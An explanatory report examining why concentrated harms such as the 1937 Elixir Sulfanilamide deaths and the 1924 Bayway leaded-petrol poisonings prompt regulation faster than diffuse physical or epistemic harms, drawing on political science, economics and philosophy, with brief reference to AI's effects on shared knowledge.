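# Why concentrated catastrophic harms attract regulation faster than diffuse epistemic harms

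## The claim, and what concentrated, diffuse and epistemic harm mean

Governments regulate some dangerous products and practices within months of a disaster, and others only decades after scientists first warned of the hazard, even when that hazard has killed more people than any disaster of its time. Political scientists, economists, lawyers and philosophers have all offered explanations for the difference. The question has returned with social media and artificial intelligence (AI), because many of the harms people fear from them are to what a society knows and believes.

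The claim is that concentrated harm, which affects a few known people or happens in one event, leads to regulation sooner than diffuse harm, which is spread thinly across millions of people. Epistemic harm, meaning harm to knowledge and belief, is usually diffuse, and it leads to regulation last, if at all.

Two contrasts sit inside that claim. One concerns how the harm is distributed. Concentrated harm falls on few people or in one event, so that people can see it and date it; diffuse harm falls thinly on many people or over many years, so that no single case stands out. The other contrast concerns what the harm damages. Physical harm damages bodies. Epistemic harm (the word means "to do with knowledge") damages people's ability to form true beliefs, or a society's means of finding out and agreeing on what is true. Either kind of damage can come in either distribution:

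| | Physical harm | Epistemic harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated** | A poisoned medicine | An election overturned after an influence campaign |
| **Diffuse** | Leaded petrol | A slow shift in what a population believes |

The medicine is an American drug that killed patients in 1937. Leaded petrol put a nerve poison into the air of whole cities. The election is Romania's 2024 presidential vote, which the country's constitutional court annulled. For the fourth cell, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) offers the term "epistemic erosion", in which many AI systems together wear down shared knowledge, though no single one undermines it. This is a forecast and nobody has yet measured it, so the evidence for the fourth cell is weaker than for the other three.

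The medicine and the slow shift in belief differ both in how widely the harm is spread and in whether it affects belief, so comparing only those two cases cannot show which difference slowed the law. The other two cells help to separate them. If leaded petrol waited decades for a rule, then thinly spread harm can be regulated late even when belief is not involved. If a state acts within days on an election, then governments do not always hold back when the subject is belief.

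### Victims with and without names

An identifiable victim is a particular person known to have suffered the harm. A statistical victim has also suffered it, but the harm is detectable only as a higher rate in a population.

Suppose a chemical in the water gives each person in a country of 300 million a one-in-a-million chance, every year, of developing a fatal cancer. It will cause about 300 deaths a year, usually between 265 and 335, for as long as it stays in the water, and nobody will ever be able to name the victims. An airliner crash that kills 300 people causes as many deaths, but its victims can be identified from the passenger list.

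Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, credits the economic term "value of statistical life" to Thomas Schelling, who in 1968 shifted the discussion from lives to risks in the hope of avoiding the moral problem of pricing a life. Banzhaf thinks the shift made that problem worse, but it gave officials a way to calculate benefits. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* takes a programme expected to save ten lives among 100,000 people and sets its benefit at the total those 100,000 would pay to each have their own risk of death fall by one in ten thousand. This doesn't require knowing which ten people would be saved. A government can therefore count statistical victims when it chooses to, and being unable to identify them doesn't necessarily prevent regulation.

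The definitions concern what anyone can know about the victims, so they don't depend on whether people respond more to named victims than to numbers. That effect is less certain than it once seemed. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, lists a 2024 attempt by Maier and colleagues to reproduce a well-known study of donations, which found no support for the effect. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists another failed replication from the same year, by Majumder and colleagues.

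### Attribution for a person and for a population

Attribution means showing that a given source caused a given harm. It can be possible for a population but not for any individual in it. *Regulating Environmental Hazards*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, estimates that 30 percent of Americans develop cancer at some point in their lives, mostly from natural causes, and says that nobody can distinguish a cancer caused by a pollutant from one that arose naturally.

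Over a life of 75 years, the chemical in the water adds 75 chances in a million to a person's risk of cancer, which raises the lifetime risk from 30 percent to 30.0075 percent. The chemical caused the disease in about one in 4,000 people with cancer. A court that asks whether the chemical more probably than not caused a patient's illness will reject all 4,000 claims, including the valid one. A survey couldn't detect so small a rise either, so the estimate of 300 deaths would have to come from studies of people or animals at much higher doses.

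If a much worse pollutant raised lifetime cancer risk from 30 to 40 percent, a competent study comparing exposed and unexposed people would easily detect the increase, and we could firmly attribute it to the pollutant at the population level. But for any one exposed patient, the odds would still be three to one that the cancer came from something else.

### Harm to a knower, and harm to what a population believes

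Much writing on harm starts from *Harm to Others*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's (1984) study of when the state may use coercion. He holds that a person suffers harm when someone wrongfully sets back one of their interests. *Carving at the Joints* (Dunne and Kotsonis, 2024) applies the idea to knowledge, where epistemic harm leaves a person worse off as a knower. Its subject is narrower than regulation (it discusses cases such as a police officer who disbelieves a witness because she is black), but its distinction between harming and wronging someone applies to regulation too. For example, a better and cheaper restaurant that drives its rival out of business harms the rival without wronging him. This looser sense of harm, which needs no wrongdoer, is more useful to a regulator, because a population can become worse at finding things out even when everyone involved behaves properly.

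A lie wrongs the listener but often does little epistemic harm, because a listener who sees through it can find things out as well as before. Epistemic harm can also occur without a lie. Brandon Carey's *Misinformation and Epistemic Harm* (2023, PhilArchive) starts from cases of misinformation in which true information leads people to true beliefs, and concludes that information is misinformation because it tends to do epistemic harm. Offence also differs from epistemic harm, since an offensive remark may be both true and useful. Feinberg gave offence its own principle, as *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) explains.

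Persuasion is hard to classify. Someone who changes their mind after hearing good evidence has suffered no epistemic harm, even if the conclusion is unwelcome. A person who stops trying to tell true from false because checking has become too tiring has suffered a substantial one, even if they hold no new false belief. Advertising, campaigning and preaching fall between these cases, and people will disagree about where a given message belongs. Much of the case against governments regulating belief rests on that disagreement.

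Collective belief is the spread of beliefs across a population, including how varied they are and how far their errors coincide. It can get worse even as every individual's judgment improves. Suppose 1,000 people each answer yes-or-no questions on their own and are right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be wrong less than once in a billion questions. Now suppose all 1,000 consult the same adviser, which is right 80 percent of the time, and repeat its answer. Each person is right more often, but the majority is now wrong on one question in five, and when it is wrong, nobody disagrees. Real people's errors are never quite independent, so the true gap is smaller, but the majority still does worse whenever a shared source replaces many separate ones. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises this as a risk of AI systems that gather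 and report information, and calls the result an epistemic "monoculture".

A critic can call such a situation bad without accusing anyone in it. *Environmental epistemology* (Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks, 2024) compares a social media platform to a house. A house without a bathroom is a bad house, even if the builders did everything right and lightning destroyed the bathroom. Similarly, a platform on which conspiracy theories spread easily can be a bad place to learn, whether or not its designers or any particular user reasoned badly.

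### Harm that no single act causes

Feinberg also named what he called accumulative harms. According to Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters*, he defined them as harms that many people's actions cause together when no single person's action would be enough. Car exhaust is the standard example, because a city full of cars makes the air unhealthy even though one car does nobody any noticeable harm.

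The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) illustrated the point with a thought experiment called the Harmless Torturers. At first, a thousand torturers each have one victim and turn the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers exactly as before, but each torturer can now truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

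Parfit uses a chain of comparisons to reject the conclusion that none of them harms anyone. If a pain cannot get worse unless the sufferer notices, then the pain after the first turn is no worse than before it, the pain after the second is no worse than after the first, and so on up to the thousandth. The victims would then end the day no worse off than they began it, which is absurd. So either pain can worsen by amounts too small to notice, or each step can be no worse than the one before it while the last is still worse than the first. In either case, Parfit argues, an act can be wrong because of effects that nobody perceives.

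Parfit adds a case that is difficult for his own argument. A single torturer presses his button once, when his victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as bad as five hundred turns would produce. Parfit is inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to base the charge of wrongdoing on what a group does together. A company that adds a little to a problem with many other sources can make the same defence as the single torturer, that its own act makes no perceptible difference.

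Shrader-Frechette (1987) objects that Parfit's treatment of imperceptible harms is less simple than he supposes, and proposes probabilistic risk assessment instead. This approach treats a tiny contribution as a tiny chance of a real harm, so the victims of accumulative harm become statistical victims, like the 300 in the example above. It works well for radiation or exhaust, where scientists can estimate the chance, but much less well for belief, because nobody has a figure for the probability that one more misleading article leaves some reader worse informed in a way that matters.

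Parfit thought ordinary morality had gone wrong about diffuse harm for a historical reason. In a small community, people who have no complaints against them have plausibly harmed no one, but once each person's acts affect millions, the absence of complaints shows very little.

Much law still applies the small-community test of who hurt whom. Accumulative harm does not fit this test, because no single act causes the damage and often no one person can show a loss. Kernohan argues that the language of rights cannot justify protecting people from such harms when they are also public, and that pollution rules should aim at preventing harm to people's interests. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, finds the same difficulty in European law on AI. She distinguishes harm to individuals and harm to groups from harm to society, such as damage to the democratic process, which goes beyond the sum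 of individual losses. A law that depends on complaints from injured individuals misses much of this societal harm, because people often do not know that a system has affected them, or lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Some have also consented, but their consent does not protect other people who bear the consequences. *Collective Societal Risks*, from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), similarly concludes that European Union rules rely on individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causality, and that the gradual effects of lawful AI systems involve none of these.

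Researchers can build the same test into their data. In *Whose Risks Count* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, coders ask which living entity each incident harmed and record "no harm" where the material shows none. They can list a whole society as the harmed party, but the study starts from incidents, and a slow change in what people believe may never produce one.

### Three dates for measuring delay

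This report measures the regulatory lag as the number of years from the first credible warning of a harm to the first binding rule against it, and to the first rule that reduced people's exposure. Each historical case therefore needs three dates. The two rules can come many years apart, because a rule may bind companies without protecting anyone, for example by requiring only a label or setting a limit above what factories already emit.

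The model for this is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), whose editors asked specialists on fourteen hazards to date the early warnings and trace what officials did about them. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, and Britain's first asbestos regulations followed 33 years later, in 1931. For chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that thin the ozone layer, the agency dates the warning to 1974 but acknowledges that some would date it earlier.

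Such dates are biased because a warning looks credible once it has proved correct, while warnings that came to nothing tend to drop out of the record. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes an analysis that found false alarms were rare compared with the hazards that governments ignored. However, the editors and their advisers chose the case studies, so the two volumes can show that long lags happen but not how common they are. The starting date is even harder to fix for epistemic harm, since there is seldom a death rate to confirm an early warning.

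### Five views of the difference

Five views compete to explain the pattern or to explain it away, and more than one may hold in the same case:

- Attention: lawmakers move after a focusing event, a sudden event that puts a problem before them and the public at the same moment, and diffuse harms rarely supply one.
- Organised interests: a group small enough, and with enough at stake per member, to act together in politics can hold off a rule that would help a scattered public a little each.
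- Proof of cause: regulators wait for attribution, which takes far longer when the harm is thin and slow.
- Justified restraint: governments should be slow to regulate belief, above all through content rules, which turn on what someone says or whether it is true, and less so through structural rules about who owns, controls or supplies information.
- Doubt: the pattern is weaker than it looks, because people remember the quick responses to disasters and the slow responses to poisons, and forget the cases that went the other way.

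## The view that regulation follows sudden events and visible victims

Legislators can deal with only a few problems at a time. Committee hearing days are limited, an evening news programme lasts half an hour, and thousands of groups compete for both. The attention view holds that legislators regulate a danger when something pushes it ahead of competing problems. Concentrated harm does this well because it happens on a known date to people whose names a newspaper can print.

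### From an event to a law

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the view its best-known form in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people in and around the federal government. He concluded that problems, proposals and political moods mostly develop separately. Officials and campaigners may keep a proposal ready for years until a problem appears that it seems to solve. When a problem becomes pressing and the mood is favourable, a "policy window" opens, and people with a draft ready can get it passed before attention fades. An accident therefore rarely creates a law from nothing, but it can help an existing draft pass.

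Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls the kind of event that opens such windows a focusing event. It is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or suggests worse to come, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of it at almost the same time as officials. The last condition matters a great deal in politics because an industry often learns of a problem with its products before anyone else and can prepare its case. A sudden disaster removes that head start. A slow rise in a disease fails most of these conditions, and the manufacturer's own scientists may notice it first.

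The psychologist Paul Slovic offered one reason some events hold attention better than others. In "Perception of Risk" (1987), he reported that ordinary people's ratings of a hazard depend less on how many people it kills in a typical year than on dread, meaning how uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly it seems. "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how such feelings spread. People judge a danger to be likely when examples come easily to mind. A vivid report supplies an example, people talk about it, others take the talk as evidence or join in so as not to seem callous, and reporters cover the growing concern, which makes the example even easier to recall. Kuran and Sunstein were criticizing costly rules against small dangers, but their argument also implies that a large danger with no memorable example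 never starts this process.

When an event harms people on a particular day, reporters can photograph it, and editors give it space unless something bigger happens that week. Legislators see the coverage, conclude that voters care, and put the problem on the agenda. Somebody then brings out a draft bill, and opponents who could have let it die in committee must oppose it in public. A diffuse harm usually doesn't get past the first step, because there is no particular day on which it becomes news.

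### News coverage and disaster relief

It is hard to show that news coverage leads governments to act, because severe disasters attract both more reporters and more help. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) found a way around this problem in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, which begins with two storms in India. The earlier storm killed 250 people during a quiet news period. American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief money. The other, in May 1999, killed 278 people on the day a pupil shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the ambassador did not declare a disaster.

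To find out whether this was more than coincidence, they collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. They needed something that changes how much coverage a disaster gets without changing the disaster itself. The Olympic Games are a good candidate because they take up news time but do not make disasters elsewhere any worse. The researchers also measured "news pressure", the minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster. On the day of the O. J. Simpson murder verdict in October 1995, those three items averaged 16 and a half minutes of each network's half-hour programme.

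Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. News pressure had a similar effect. In one version of the model, the probability of relief rises by 0.0442 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of deaths and falls by 0.0078 for each extra minute of news pressure. News pressure differed by 9.77 minutes between the quietest and busiest periods. A disaster in the busiest period therefore needed about 5.6 times as many deaths as one in the quietest period to have the same chance of American relief (e^(0.0078 × 9.77 / 0.0442) ≈ 5.6).

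Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether the Olympics distract officials as well as editors, in which case coverage would not be the cause. When they removed the four most politically charged summer Games (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984), the link with relief was just as strong. They also dropped the busiest third of news periods in each year, when officials were most likely to be preoccupied, and got similar but less precise estimates. Across all disasters, they think coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points, because the worst disasters get help anyway and the smallest never do. For disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, the estimate is around 70 points, with a wide margin of error.

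Their most quoted figure is that for every person who dies in a volcanic eruption, 38,920 people would have to die in a food shortage for the two disasters to have the same chance of coverage. The networks covered about 30 percent of volcanic disasters and earthquakes, but fewer than 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. The exact ratio is unreliable because it comes from extrapolating a curve and the data include only 38 food shortages, but eruptions clearly need fewer deaths to get covered. Andrew Natsios, who later ran the American aid agency, argued in 1995 that slow disasters get less coverage because they offer fewer spectacular events to report.

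However, their data also pose a difficulty for the attention view. Droughts received American relief 30 percent of the time and volcanic disasters 27 percent, even though droughts got little television coverage. The average drought killed far more people, which probably explains much of this, but it still means that a government can respond to a slow disaster without much television coverage.

Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, extended the study of coverage beyond American television. They used 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries to measure how much more one country's press wrote about another in the three days after a disaster there. Coverage rose by 7.4 percent after earthquakes, 2.9 percent after transport and other technological accidents, 2.1 percent after wildfires and 1.3 percent after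 storms. They detected no reliable rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. A version covering over 2,600 disasters, down from 3,769, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, and the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) reports the same pattern.

Floods received relatively little coverage even though they often arrive overnight and kill people in a particular place, which suggests that suddenness is not enough. Birkland's condition that a focusing event should be rare may explain this, since floods are the most common natural disaster and make up about a third of Eisensee and Strömberg's sample. Coverage also depended on death tolls, rising substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people, and on ties between countries. Fetzer and Garg estimate that a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about as much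 extra coverage in Germany as one that kills 43 in Italy. Still, the type of disaster, its death toll and duration, and the ties between countries together explained only about 19 percent of the variation in coverage.

### Whether people care more about a named victim

Many accounts of the attention view add the psychological premise that people feel more for one identified person than for many anonymous ones. The standard example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987 and received over $700,000 from strangers. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), Small and Loewenstein tested the idea without telling people anything about the victim. In one experiment, people gave more to a housing charity when it had already chosen the family that would benefit than when it was about to choose one from the same list. In 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Paul Slovic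 reported that donors gave more to an identified victim than to victims described by statistics. They also found that teaching donors about this inconsistency made them give less to the identified victim but no more to the statistical victims.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the 2007 study in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and did not reproduce its result. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, and FORRT records an upper limit of 0.3 percent. An earlier analysis that pooled 41 results had found only a weak effect, which almost disappeared when Maier and colleagues corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive findings.

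Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a different experiment, which had found that identification matters only when there is a single victim. They asked 2,003 Americans to imagine donating part of a $5 payment to save either one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and pictures. The combination of a single victim and identifying details explained about 6 percent of the variation in the original study and none in theirs. Their test was limited because the money was imaginary and because many people offered the full $5, so they could not have given more to a named child. Neither replication repeated the 2003 experiments. Even so, there is now little reason to base a theory of regulation on the idea that a name makes people more generous.

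Most of the attention view does not depend on people feeling more sympathy for a named victim than for a statistic. Eisensee and Strömberg suggest four ways coverage could lead to relief, and none requires that difference in sympathy. Viewers may lobby their representatives, politicians may want good publicity, officials may take coverage as a sign that the public cares, and coverage may make people think a disaster is important.

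An identifiable victim is also useful to institutions for reasons unrelated to generosity. A reporter can interview a bereaved family, a court can hear their claim, and a committee can call them as witnesses. A campaign for age limits on social media can therefore put a particular child's parents in front of legislators, but it cannot do the same with a small fall in average wellbeing. Names made no difference to donors, but nationality did. People in Majumder and colleagues' experiment offered less to children presented as Russian than to children presented as American, which fits the finding that newspapers cover disasters more when their readers have friends in the affected country.

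This changes the practical advice for campaigners against a diffuse harm. If sympathy for individuals were the main cause of regulation, they could solve their problem by publishing a photograph of one suffering person. If news and politics matter more, they also need an event that makes the story urgent and an audience that sees the victims as people like themselves.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the law of 1938

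Disaster relief is an easy test of the attention view, because an ambassador can release a small sum without a vote and no industry objects. Legislation is a harder test, and the best-known example is a change in American drug law. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require manufacturers to test a medicine for safety before selling it. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided in 1937 to sell sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and the company checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance.

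Massengill sent out 633 shipments starting in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association, which identified the poison and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the shipments. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, counts 71 adults and 34 children killed by the missing gallons. The FDA could legally seize the product only because its label was false, since "elixir" meant a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. The company could have legally sold it as a "solution".

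One mother wrote to President Roosevelt about hearing her daughter scream with pain and begged him to stop such sales. He signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, a little over eight months after the first reports from Tulsa. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) gives the usual reading, that Congress passed the Act in reaction to the deaths. *Part II* of the FDA's history of itself agrees that the public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress".

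The best evidence for the attention view may come from Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner at the time. He pointed out that other medicines had been killing people under the same weak law, including dinitrophenol, which had also blinded some users and was still doing so. Those victims had died one by one, in different places over several years, and Congress had not acted. A cluster of deaths in one autumn then prompted it to act. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had a reliable count of the earlier deaths, but the legal gap was the same in both cases.

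But this account begins too late in the sequence of events. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it the "tragedy narrative" and say it is a commonplace among scholars of regulation. They list thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects, among the dramatic events, but describe it as a slowly emerging epidemic rather than an instant disaster. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, quote their complaint that the belief is so widely held that it "remains virtually unexamined". Balleisen and colleagues add that some crises, such as American mass shootings and Hurricane Katrina, have arguably produced no significant change in regulation, while the American programme against acid rain began without a crisis. The deaths in 1924 of refinery workers who made the additive for leaded petrol were also sudden,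 and they too led to no lasting rule.

The bill's history complicates the tragedy narrative. David Cavers, a law professor who helped to draft the original bill, published an account of it soon after the law passed. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* dates the bill's introduction to June 1933, more than four years before the first patient died, and officials had been criticising the 1906 law for longer still. The lag is therefore eight months counted from the deaths and at least five years counted from the bill. The Senate had passed a version in May 1935 and another in March 1937, and the House had passed its own in June 1936 by 151 votes to 27. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. He admits he was not a neutral observer, but the votes support his view. The deaths may still have hurried a Congress that had let the bill lapse before, though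 there is no way to test this.

They did change the law's content. Cavers thinks the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had enacted any of the earlier bills, because none of them required approval before sale. Within weeks, Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor, proposed requiring manufacturers to satisfy the government that new drugs were safe before selling them. The Senate passed this without debate, and a similar provision went into the final Act. Carpenter (2007) explains in *Reputation and Power* that this mattered so much because many agencies can punish a company after it sells a harmful product, but very few can keep the product off the market. The rule also protected statistical victims, since nobody can name the people an unsold drug would have killed.

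This fits Kingdon's account fairly well, with a sympathetic senator and an almost finished bill ready when the window opened. The claim that public pressure led to the Act looks weaker. Newspapers had carried warnings about the medicine, but they gave the legislation little coverage. Over five years the *New York Times* mentioned the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. Cavers attributes the sparse coverage to publishers' fear of losing advertising revenue. If he is right, the attention view implies especially slow action on harms from which news companies profit, as they did from misleading advertising.

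The bill would have let the FDA police advertisements as well as labels, but the deaths had little effect on this provision. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress left advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission gained stronger powers, but in most cases it could still only order a company to stop making a false claim. Makers of patent medicines had lobbied for this outcome. False claims were a real danger, but harder to see than a poison. Banbar, an extract of a weed called horsetail, was harmless in itself, but a diabetic who believed the maker's claims and took it instead of insulin would die. Before the 1938 Act, the government had prosecuted Banbar's producer and lost.

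The Act also dealt with a much more diffuse poison. Fruit growers sprayed their crops with lead and arsenic compounds, and some residue stayed on the fruit. Under the old law, the FDA had the extremely difficult task of convincing a jury that a seemingly tiny amount endangered health. The new bill gave official limits the force of law, so the government would only have to prove that a shipment exceeded them. The International Apple Association fought for the power to challenge those limits in local federal courts, and the House passed the bill with that provision on 1 June 1938. The final Act kept a milder version. Nobody could point to a particular person the residue had killed, and the growers had an association to speak for them in Washington.

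## Leaded petrol and the view that organised interests decide

Unlike the apple growers, the people who ate the sprayed fruit had no association in Washington. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that such an imbalance is normal and can arise without corruption or public indifference.

### Five firms against a hundred million people

Suppose a proposed rule would cost five firms $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. The firms would lose $500 million and the public would gain $1 billion, so the country would be $500 million better off.

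A citizen who spent $50 on a trip to testify for the rule would end up $40 poorer even if her testimony were certain to win it. In practice she might have one chance in a million of making the difference, so her expected gain is a thousandth of a cent. And if other people win the rule without her, she gets the $10 anyway.

By contrast, if a firm spends $5 million on lawyers and lobbyists and makes the rule ten percentage points less likely, it gains $10 million on average, even if the other four firms do nothing. The five firms can also meet, split the bill and notice when one of them fails to pay. Olson concluded that small groups with large stakes tend to organise, while large groups with small stakes usually don't unless somebody can compel people to join or offer members something extra, such as cheap insurance.

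On this view a disaster may change less than it seems to, because the public soon turns to other things while the firms' lawyers keep working. The economist George Stigler went further in 1971 and argued that industries often seek regulation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, list the four things he thought firms want from a government: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, control over substitute products, and fixed prices. They also point out that his evidence was thin. Stigler found that states with short railway hauls set stricter limits on lorry weights, and took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But those states may simply be more densely populated, so that heavy lorries endanger more people there.

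### Wilson's four types of regulatory politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that this kind of theory was misguided. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test it. Wilson classified policies by asking whether their costs, and separately their benefits, fall on a few or on many:

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
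|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: an organised few resist, and somebody has to speak for the many |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics: the few who gain lobby, and hardly anyone objects | Majoritarian politics: neither side organises much, and broad opinion decides |

Stanford GSB's handout *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) gives telecommunications as an example of interest-group politics and public works on rivers and harbours as an example of client politics. The rule that costs five firms $100 million each falls under entrepreneurial politics, where Olson's logic suggests that nothing will pass. Wilson thought that such rules do pass when a policy entrepreneur, such as a senator, campaigner or official, takes up the public's side. The entrepreneur may want votes or a reputation,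 or may simply believe in the cause. Wilson's student Paul Quirk writes in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* that Wilson's greatest contribution was to show how much such motives vary. Quirk also thinks the typology has a large gap because it ignores whether an issue divides liberals from conservatives.

Wilson uses "concentrated" to describe interests, and a concentrated harm need not create a concentrated interest. The families who lost someone to Elixir Sulfanilamide did not know one another, had no organisation and had no continuing business in Washington. A concentrated interest can also oppose a diffuse harm. If a chemical that slightly poisons everybody also ruins a few manufacturers' equipment, those manufacturers will lobby against it to protect their business.

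### One substance, two kinds of harm

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped "knock", the premature firing that limited an engine's power. Alcohol also worked, and Kovarik (2005), in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, shows that the company had been studying it since 1916. But General Motors could patent the lead additive, while anyone with a still could make alcohol. In March 1923 Midgley told his superior, Charles Kettering, to expect at least a fifth of the American petrol market at three cents gross a gallon, or about $36 million a year. General Motors shared the business with the chemical company DuPont, which already owned part of it, and Standard Oil of New Jersey, an even smaller group than the five firms in the example.

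In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark had already warned the US Public Health Service that the additive was "a serious menace to the public health" and that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz describe the response in *A 'Gift of God'?*. The assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year, and advised relying on the industry's data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont's chairman about the risk, Midgley replied that nobody had gathered any experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. A few weeks later Midgley cancelled his lectures and went to Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

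Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in February 1923. Kovarik reports that seven workers at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey died over the next year and a half, and that nobody outside the companies connected the deaths. Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five men died at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, across the water from New York City. Another 35 of the 49 workers in the lead unit suffered tremors, palsies or hallucinations. A supervisor suggested the men had gone insane from overwork. Every major New York newspaper covered what reporters called "looney gas".

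New York City, New York State, Philadelphia and many other places banned the sale of leaded petrol, and New Jersey closed the plant. New York City's ban came within days of the first death and lasted more than three years. The attention view predicts this quick response, which for a while also protected people from the diffuse harm. A General Motors lawyer later complained that the newspapers had confused the danger of making the additive with the danger of using it.

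The case comes close to an experiment because one additive from one group of companies did concentrated harm to workers and diffuse harm to everyone who breathed exhaust, in the same country and at the same time. But the workers absorbed the pure liquid and developed violent symptoms within days, while the public took in tiny amounts of lead dust and had no visible symptoms. The public therefore lacked proof as well as organisation, and the comparison alone cannot show which mattered more.

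The two harms also needed different remedies. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, said that a company could control conditions in a factory, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" The companies made their plants safer and kept selling the product.

### The conference of 1925 and the study of 252 people

On Christmas Eve 1924, according to an investigation from Type Investigations (2000), executives from all three companies visited Cumming to request a federal inquiry with public hearings. A favourable national verdict would help them against the local bans. The companies had also paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, under a contract that gave their joint venture, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, a right to approve what the Bureau published. The Bureau released its reassuring results the day after the fifth Bayway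 death.

The conference met in Washington on 20 May 1925, after Ethyl had agreed to suspend sales, and finished in under seven hours. Frank Howard, speaking for the company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Midgley had recently told chemists that no other material would work. The Commerce Department had just reported that about two dozen industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends, but the organisers dropped a planned discussion of alternatives. The alternatives were not necessarily as cheap as lead. Midgley had put the cost of alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon in 1921, though the Ford company quoted 10 to 20 cents for a German process in 1925. A penny's worth of lead treated a gallon of petrol, so drivers as well as companies stood to lose from a ban.

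Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought Congress might pass a law if leaded petrol "kills enough people soon enough to impress the public". He thought it more likely that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel, in cars that could run on nothing else, before the public or the government noticed. The government responded to this difference between concentrated and diffuse harm as he had predicted.

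Most public health officials at the conference disagreed with him because they thought it unfair to ban a useful product without firm evidence that it hurt the public. The president of the American Public Health Association said that city death statistics showed nothing to justify a ban. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of sales would have produced some poisonings if the petrol were dangerous. He had also written an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for its safety, and few people knew that Ethyl was paying him as a consultant. But most of the others seem to have been sincere.

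Cumming then appointed a committee of university scientists, who took seven months to report on 252 men in Ohio. They compared 77 drivers who used leaded petrol with 36 who did not, and 57 garage workers who handled it with 21 who did not. The remaining 61 men worked in factories with serious lead dust. The committee found more lead in the bodies of men who worked with leaded petrol, and some damage to red blood cells, but no outward signs of poisoning. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed and used the fuel.

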